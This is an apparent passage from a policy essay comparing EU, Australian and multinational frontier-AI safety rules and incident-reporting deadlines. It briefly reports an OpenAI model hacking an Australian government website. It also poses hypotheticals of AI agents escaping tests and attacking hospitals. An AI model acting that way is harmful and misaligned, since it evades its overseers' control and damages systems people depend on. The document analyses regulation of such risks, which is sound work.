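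Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework before putting a model on the European market. Zhang and colleagues list the four dangers the framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and strategic manipulation of people. The developer defines tiers of risk by what a model can measurably do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimates when one of its models might reach it. It also chooses what will trigger lighter tests between the main evaluations, such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users. In a report to the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the developer describes the model and explains why it considers the risk acceptable.

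The template fills some gaps in the companies' own documents. Every signatory has to assess manipulation and cyberattacks, although OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* no longer tracks political persuasion and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold in July 2026. A developer can cover these risks in a separate document.

Two developers can still fill in the same template differently. Each decides where its tiers begin and how much risk is acceptable, although it must now defend those choices to an official who can compare them with its rivals'. The Code often refers to the "state of the art" in testing and safeguards, and an industry body could help define that term. A demanding definition would raise the standard for everyone, but if the definition were weak, all the body's members could use it to excuse poor testing and safeguards.

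Independent experts wrote the Code under the AI Office's supervision. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and nearly a thousand participants, including companies, researchers and campaigners, could comment on the drafts. The Commission had fined German carmakers for an agreement they made privately, but here it convened the competing AI developers itself and decided whether to accept the Code. Developers still have to obey competition law, but the Code gave them a common template without a private agreement.

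By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral had signed the EU's Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

Meta must still comply with the law despite its refusal. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while Meta has to prove it in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of €40 billion, the maximum fine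 is €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times what California can seek for a single violation.

In principle, these powers remove much of the information asymmetry, because a developer that withholds a test result now risks a fine. But the AI Office needs enough specialists to know which results to request. The developer also usually decides when a model is ready to show, and most of the Code's duties concern models that will be offered to European customers.

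The developers had better access to the drafters than their critics did. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the chairs held separate workshops for model providers, while most other participants had to submit questions online and vote on which ones should be answered. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since these companies would have to apply the Code and knew the most about their own tests. Still, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every developer had to assess to a list of further risks to consider.

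That change suited the companies, but their access does not prove that they caused it. The experts may have concluded that other laws handled discrimination better. Meta's refusal also suggests that the developers did not get everything they wanted. The evidence that companies influenced the agenda is stronger than the evidence that any of them dictated a particular clause.

### Australia's unfinished rules

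Australia moved towards compulsory rules after an OpenAI model hacked a government website carrying Medicare statistics. On 10 November 2026, the prime minister and three other ministers announced a plan to legislate the Australian AI Standards. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, describes the plan and what the government has left undecided.

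In a letter to the prime minister on 12 October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended six duties for every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country. Developers would have to keep their models secure during development and use, identify and manage serious risks, and let independent evaluators examine the models. They would also have to report incidents to the government "rapidly", publish a safety framework, and adapt to new rules as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would give the regulator technical help.

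The announcement does not specify which companies count as frontier developers, or whether the test will be computing power, capability, revenue or something else. It also does not specify what evaluators may see, what counts as a serious risk or an incident, how many hours "rapidly" means, how large the penalties are, or whether directors could be personally liable. It sets no starting date. The committee's full report was due by 30 November.

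On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the hack. One is to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend or an AI agent causes a cyber incident. Another is to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A duty that covered near misses would go well beyond the Chinese rules. Under such a duty, the developer in the Hangzhou example might have to report an agent that broke out of its test, even if it was stopped before it reached the hospital.

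Those protections could determine how much developers disclose. The committee wanted to limit how the government could use volunteered information against the company that provided it, but the ministers' announcement did not mention such limits. The Frontier Model Forum similarly lets members use a disclosure only for listed purposes. Australia's difficulty is protecting companies that report honestly without also protecting the carelessness they report. A law could, for example, reduce penalties for companies that report promptly while leaving the regulator free to act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

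### One incident, several governments

Some governments have tried to agree on principles directly with developers. In November 2026, Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration backed by the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. BetaKit reports that the companies promised to give early warnings and to shut down systems that go wrong before the damage spreads. The American and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google and Meta. The signatories have not explained how anyone will enforce the promises.

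An industry body whose members sell worldwide would therefore have to fit their frameworks to several national plans at once. Incident reporting is one example of how hard this is. Suppose that in February 2027 an American developer's agent escapes from a test and attacks a company that runs hospitals in Shanghai, San Francisco, New York, Paris and Sydney. The developer and the hospitals all notice the attack at 9:00 on a Monday, Shanghai time, and it meets every condition for reporting. The Chinese deadline in the table comes from 李 and colleagues, and the European and American deadlines come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

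| Place | What starts the clock | Report due, Shanghai time |
|---|---|---|
| China | An incident above the lowest grade | Monday, 13:00 |
| California | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tuesday, 9:00 |
| European Union | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Wednesday, 9:00 |
| New York | A safety incident | Thursday, 9:00 |
| Australia | Undecided | "Rapidly" |

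The industry body could tell its members to meet the shortest deadline everywhere, but a report written in four hours would contain little beyond the fact of the attack. Different organizations would also have to file the reports, because the Chinese rule binds the operator of the damaged network, which is the hospital, while the American and European rules bind the developer. The hospital in Shanghai would struggle to report that an AI agent attacked it unless the developer had already told it.

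Differences in definitions cause more trouble than differences in deadlines. If the developer stops the agent just before it does any damage, the event may not be reportable in China, while Australia might want it reported as a near miss. A common rule based on actual harm would leave Australia uninformed about such events, but one that covered every near miss would lead companies to volunteer evidence against themselves in jurisdictions that do not protect it.

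The body could still standardise the first page of a report, which might give the time, the model, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and whom the developer has warned. Each government could accept that page and then ask for whatever else its own law requires. Members could draft the page without discussing prices, release dates or unreleased products, so drafting it should carry little antitrust risk.

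Technical details are harder to share between countries. In China, an incident that involves a flaw in a network product must also be reported to an industry ministry platform within two days. A government that learns of an unrepaired flaw can warn the people who depend on the product, or it can use the flaw to spy on them. American and Chinese developers would therefore hesitate to send each other's governments a working method of attack. An industry body that promised to give every government the same full report would probably lose members in both countries. It would do better to send the warning to everyone and the method only to those who can repair the flaw.
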